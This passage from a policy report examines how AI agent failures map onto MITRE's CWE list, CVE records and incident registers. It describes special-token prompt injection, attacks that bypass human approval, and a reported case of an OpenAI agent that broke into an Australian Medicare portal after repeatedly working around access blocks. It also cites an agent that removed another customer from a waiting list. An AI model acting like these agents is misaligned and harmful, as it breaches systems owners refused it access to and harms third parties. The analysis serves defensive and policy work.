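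At least three people should then score every threat without seeing each other's answers. Some threats should have known answers, to identify raters who don't search properly or who accept matches too easily. For example, raters should find CWE-89 for model output that alters a fixed database query, and they should find no close match for the two ink sellers.

Raters should also record which entry they chose, because two people can both answer "partial" with different entries in mind. CWE has so many entries that a rater can easily miss a relevant one and report a gap that doesn't exist. A gap is much more likely if three people independently find no match, but someone who knows CWE well should still search again before anyone proposes a new entry.

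## Should AI failures go into CWE or into a separate catalogue?

A gap in CWE doesn't necessarily mean that MITRE should add an entry. Some people want AI flaws in the existing lists because AI products are software. Others want a separate catalogue, with its own identifiers and severity scores, because agents fail in ways that ordinary programs don't. There is also a case for recording all AI incidents, even when no patch is possible.

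### One list for all software

MITRE's AI view cites two works whose titles sum up the case for one list. Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* in 2023. Spring gave a talk called *AI Systems Are Software Systems* at the VulnCon conference in April 2026.

The vulnerability records support this view, since none of the ten most common labels on GitHub's advisories for LLM software is specific to AI. A company that already scans for command injection and trains its programmers to avoid it can do the same for its agents without learning new terms. If a separate AI catalogue had its own entry for shell commands that contain a model's output, the same mistake would have two ID numbers, and anyone who counted only one would undercount it.

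CWE has expanded to new subjects before, adding hardware weaknesses in 2020. It also has an entry for faults between components that each work correctly, CWE-435 (Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities). One entry beneath it, CWE-444, covers a web proxy and a server that interpret differently where one request ends and the next begins, which can let an attacker smuggle a request past the proxy. Each program's interpretation may be reasonable on its own, and the vulnerability appears only when they are connected.

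CWE-435 is a Pillar, so it is too general to match any specific failure between agents. But it shows that MITRE can accept an entry about components that each work as designed. An entry on agents that approve each other's work without independent evidence could well go there, though the example of the two ink sellers would still not fit.

### Separate identifiers and scores

The best argument for a separate catalogue is that existing records leave out facts that matter for agents. For example, the structured fields of Kiro Web's CVE record don't show which models the flaw depended on. A record for agents could list the model, its tools and permissions, and how often the failure occurred in repeated tests. A separate catalogue could also include harms that CWE's definitions exclude, such as a calendar agent giving the convenient meeting times to one country's employees.

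Speed is another argument for a separate catalogue. MITRE took more than 14 months to publish CWE-1434, the entry on model settings. In about the same time, Microsoft's red team tested deployed agents and added seven failure modes to its taxonomy.

Two projects already provide parts of a separate system. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is an open collection of failures in AI systems, sorted into security, ethics and performance. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) combines a conventional severity score with ratings of an agent's features, such as its autonomy, tools and memory.

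It makes sense to treat a flaw as more serious when the agent can schedule bank transfers. But what an agent can do often depends on how the customer has set it up, so one published score can't be right for everyone. Severity also depends on how often a failure happens. Two invoice systems could have identical feature ratings, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would happen about once a day in a system that handles 1,000 invoices a day and about once every 100 days in one that handles ten.

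A new catalogue would also have to solve the problems that make CWE entries slow to write. Developers won't know what to change just because "rogue agent" has an identifier. A catalogue that accepts such entries can grow quickly, but it will be less useful for preventing failures.

### Incidents with nothing to patch

Some failures involve no product flaw. In March 2025, a contractor uploaded personal data to ChatGPT about people who had applied to a New South Wales housing programme. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists this as incident 1228. The state authority responded with new guidance restricting the use of unauthorised AI platforms. ChatGPT accepted the text, as it is supposed to, so a CWE entry would be the wrong way to describe what happened.

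An incident register can also include cases that nobody understands yet. If the checker in the invoice system approves a wrong payment, the company can report the loss, the agents involved and the messages they exchanged. Researchers could later compare several reports and find a common cause. PLOVER, CWE's predecessor, began in much the same way.

However, such registers depend heavily on what becomes public. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects cases automatically from news sources, so it would probably miss a single lost payment that a company didn't publicize. The AI Incident Database has fields for who allegedly developed and deployed a system and whom it harmed, but these don't identify a mistake that other developers can avoid.

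### How an entry gets into CWE

Anyone can propose a weakness to the CWE Program, the MITRE-run effort that maintains the list. The program's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE* describes a web form that requires contact information, details of the suggestion, related weaknesses and references.

The CWE Program's *Guidelines for Content Submissions* divides the rest of the process into 18 phases. The CWE team first checks whether the proposal is within CWE's scope, looks for common problems, discusses both with the submitter, and accepts or rejects the proposal. The submitter of an accepted proposal then provides more than ten further fields, including mitigations, consequences and code examples. Finally, the team assigns a number, prepares the entry and publishes it in a new version of CWE.

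Most of the work on CWE proposals happens in public. According to the CWE Program's *CWE Content Development Repository*, each proposal has its own discussion page on GitHub, with labels for its current phase and any unresolved problems. Outsiders can comment, but the program asks them not to conduct their own reviews or tell submitters what to do. Cisco writes that the AI Working Group reviews AI-related proposals through this repository.

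The most common problem for AI proposals is likely to be the rule that an entry must describe a weakness. The guidelines warn against names and summaries that focus on an attack, a missing mitigation or a technical impact. "Agent goal hijack" would fail because it names an attack, "missing guardrail" because it names a missing mitigation, and "memory leakage" because it names an impact. The CWE Program also discourages vague mitigations such as "use defense in depth", but these are often the most honest advice for a flaw that a model learned in training.

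Submitters should also cite several published vulnerabilities where they know of any. This puts failures between agents at a disadvantage, because they rarely get CVE records. MITRE can still publish an entry without a clear CVE example, as it did with CWE-1434.

The guidelines also warn of delays when a proposal needs original research or belongs to a part of CWE that MITRE would have to reorganise. Proposals about multi-agent systems are likely to meet both conditions. Even in an established field, a single entry can take considerable work. The CWE Program thanked 26 people for their work on CWE-1461, a hardware entry.

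In September 2026, the CWE program announced a Cross-Domain Special Interest Group to improve how people define and use weaknesses across software, hardware and AI. Its core members will meet for an hour each month, and it will hold quarterly workshops for everyone else. MITRE says the group unifies earlier efforts in separate domains, but still lists the AI Working Group alongside it. A cross-domain group could be useful for agents, since their failures often combine a learned behaviour with an ordinary permission problem, but it won't help much if it only brings together the same few experts who already attend the other groups' meetings.

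### Two AI proposals from December 2025

Reserved markers separate the developer's instructions from the user's messages in a chat model's prompt. The CWE Program's *Improper Neutralization of Reserved Special Tokens in AI Instruction Streams* (2025) is a proposal about products that let outsiders insert these markers. A user could type the marker for a developer's instruction, followed by their own instruction, and the model might treat that instruction as the developer's.

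This would make a good Base entry because the markers have an exact form, so a program can remove or escape them. It would also probably fit Kiro Web's flaw better than CWE-1427 does. It wouldn't cover a planted instruction in plain English, but it would separate a problem that developers can fix from one they can only reduce. By April 2026, an analyst was reviewing the proposal.

*Bypass of Human Authorization Controls* (2025), a proposal submitted to the CWE Program, covers attacks that get an agent to do something dangerous without the human approval it should need. The submitter reports more than 20 such vulnerabilities in products including Claude, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Copilot. By April, the CWE team had only acknowledged receiving the proposal.

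The problem is real, but the proposal combines several mistakes under the name of an attack. In one, a regular expression meant to recognise safe commands also accepts unsafe ones, which resembles CWE-625 (Permissive Regular Expression). In another, an LLM decides whether a person needs to approve the action. In a third, the person sees a message unrelated to what the agent is about to do, which resembles CWE-451 (User Interface (UI) Misrepresentation of Critical Information). A developer would fix each mistake differently, so the proposal would probably work better as additions to existing entries or as two or three narrower new entries.

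The CWE team hadn't rejected either proposal. In version 5.0, MITRE changed CWE-356, an entry close to the second proposal. It used to cover interfaces that don't warn users of unsafe actions, and is now called Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action. The new name is a much better fit for an agent that deletes documents without asking. It may justify a higher grade for excessive autonomy, although a missing approval step still differs from one that an attacker can bypass.

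### What Schema 8.0 changes

A schema specifies which fields an entry can have and how software should read them. The CWE Program's *News & Events* (2026) describes Schema 8.0, which the program released with CWE 5.0 in October.

The CWE submission guidelines list 16 phases of development, from policy to manufacturing, but none for collecting data or training a model. Schema 8.0 adds a separate set of phases for AI, which MITRE can use to state when a weakness arises, when to look for it and when to prevent it. For instance, an entry on accepting anonymous training examples without review would no longer have to place the mistake under a general phase such as implementation.

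Another change lets MITRE state an entry's dimensions explicitly, record the dimensions on which two related entries differ, and add a note about their relationship. In the link between prompt injection (CWE-1427) and command injection (CWE-77), it could explain that a prompt has no fixed grammar, so the usual remedy for command injection doesn't fully transfer. MITRE hasn't got far with this yet. Its list of changes in version 5.0 includes new dimensions for CWE-1426, but not for CWE-1427 or CWE-1434.

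Schema 8.0 also has an "Overlaps" relation, for the uncommon case where two entries cover some of the same mistakes. If MITRE accepted the proposal on reserved markers, it could use this relation to connect the new entry with CWE-1427. That would make it easier to add AI entries without first reorganising the older ones. Analysts would still have to choose a label for each vulnerability, and two analysts could label the same vulnerability differently.

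These changes make AI weaknesses easier to describe once someone has identified them, but they don't supply the missing root-cause research, provide a dependable fix for prompt injection, or change what counts as a weakness. The submission guidelines define an entry's consequences as the harm that results if an attacker exploits the weakness. MITRE could list overpriced ink under "Other", one of the permitted types of harm, but the case of the sellers' agents would still involve no attacker and no mistake.

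Some users won't see the improvements for a while. The new format can break programs that read CWE data, so the CWE Program also released version 4.21 in the old format on the same day. The old format includes some of the new information only as notes or in a reduced form, so tools that still use it may be unable to sort advice by AI phase.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

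The portal's flaw sounds like an ordinary software weakness. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI told the government that the server carried out instructions OpenAI's model had submitted on the public reporting page, without requiring an account or password. That suggests code injection (CWE-94) if the instructions were program code, or OS command injection (CWE-78) if they were operating-system commands. If the server had exposed an administrator's function without a login, missing authentication (CWE-306) would fit better. The published description is too brief to choose between them, but a person could have exploited any of these flaws, and the fix would be the same whether a person or a model did.

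The agent's conduct is harder to classify under CWE. The agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks, according to the AI Incident Database entry headed *Services Australia*. Excess privilege (CWE-250) doesn't explain this well, because a research agent needs to send requests to public websites. CWE also describes products, and this agent may not have been part of one. OpenAI found the activity while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work, so there may be no released version to patch.

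Someone could still describe part of the problem as a weakness: "The product lets an agent keep looking for other ways to reach a resource after the resource's owner has refused access." A developer could add a rule to the agent's web tool:

```python
response = fetch(url)
if response.status in (401, 403):
    pause_for_review(url)
```

The two numbers are standard website replies meaning that the visitor must log in or may not enter. This rule would stop an agent at the first such refusal, and a tester could easily check that it works. But websites also refuse many harmless requests, so reviewers might soon approve everything. The rule would also miss an agent that found a security hole on its first attempt, or a refusal that took another form. The entry would pass the question about causes, but its advice would only partly work.

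It also wouldn't explain why the agent treated a refusal as an obstacle. Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), discusses this kind of behaviour in a notice about a different incident. ASD reports that an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request, and couldn't undo the change. It calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, which means achieving a stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

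A useful record of such conduct would include the task, the model, its tools and every step it took. Investigators could then repeat the task in a copy of the portal and measure how often the model breaks in. In comments Scimex published on a separate incident in July, an expert argued that evaluators must examine an agent's whole sequence of actions, because they can't tell from a single output how the danger developed.

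| What happened | Suitable record |
|---|---|
| The server ran instructions from the public | An existing CWE entry, such as CWE-94 |
| Other organisations use the same vulnerable software, if any do | A CVE record with the affected versions |
| The agent continued after access blocks | An incident report with the full sequence of actions |
| The agent's web tool had no rule for refusals | Possibly a new CWE entry |
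| The model tends to work around refusals | Test results for that model, with the number of runs |

No single catalogue suits every row. Treating AI systems as software works well for the portal and may work for the web tool, but the agent's conduct needs an incident report. A separate AI catalogue could hold the test results, though it would add little to the record of the portal's flaw. It makes sense to record mistakes in CWE and events in an incident register, and to link the two. Otherwise, someone who read only about the code injection would repair the portal but leave the agent unchanged, and reading only about the agent might lead them to leave the portal open to the next attacker.

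### What depends on the choice

A code scanner might have found the portal's flaw and reported it under a CWE number, but it couldn't find a model's tendency to work around refusals, which testers have to measure over many runs. If CWE listed both, a buyer could easily assume that a scanner advertised as supporting CWE looks for both.

Procurement has a similar problem. MITRE says customers can use its AI view to ask developers to meet minimum expectations for secure code. A contract could require that an agent have no unnecessary privileges (CWE-250), and the customer could check the permissions on its accounts. A promise that the agent won't "go rogue" is much harder to enforce. The customer would do better to specify a test, the number of runs, the highest acceptable failure rate and a deadline for reporting incidents.

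The Medicare case shows why that deadline matters. OpenAI says it discovered the activity in mid-August, but it didn't notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny also describes delays on the government's side. Services Australia, the agency responsible, read OpenAI's email on 11 September, told ASD on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

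How people classify an event can affect where they report it and how quickly. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* page is for people who find flaws in the agency's systems, and it directs reports of cyber-attacks to a separate ASD form. OpenAI had both a flaw and an intrusion to report.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the act covers products and not how someone deploys an agent. If a similar breach happened in Europe, the maker of the portal's software might have to report the flaw, but the company running the agent would probably have no duty under this rule unless the flaw was in its own product. Adding entries to CWE wouldn't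 close that gap, but a legal duty to report serious incidents involving agents could.

CWE labels are also becoming a condition of taking part in vulnerability reporting. The CVE Program has planned a six-month pilot in which selected frontier AI researchers can assign CVE identifiers. They must provide reproducible evidence, have people validate their findings and supply a complete CWE mapping. These are sensible safeguards against large numbers of poor reports, but the reproducibility requirement will exclude many failures that vary between runs. The mapping requirement may also encourage researchers to choose the nearest CWE entry when none fits well.

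The US government is reviewing its National Vulnerability Database, which adds information such as severity scores and CWE labels to CVE records. In August 2026, NIST, the standards institute that runs the database, asked for advice on modernising it. In response, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes to the wider CVE system in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. If the database continues to hold only flaws with CVE identifiers, it will not be able to record the Medicare agent's conduct, whatever MITRE adds to CWE. NIST could keep that limit and add a field linking each vulnerability to reports of incidents in which an agent exploited it. That would be much easier than turning the database into a register of every kind of AI failure.
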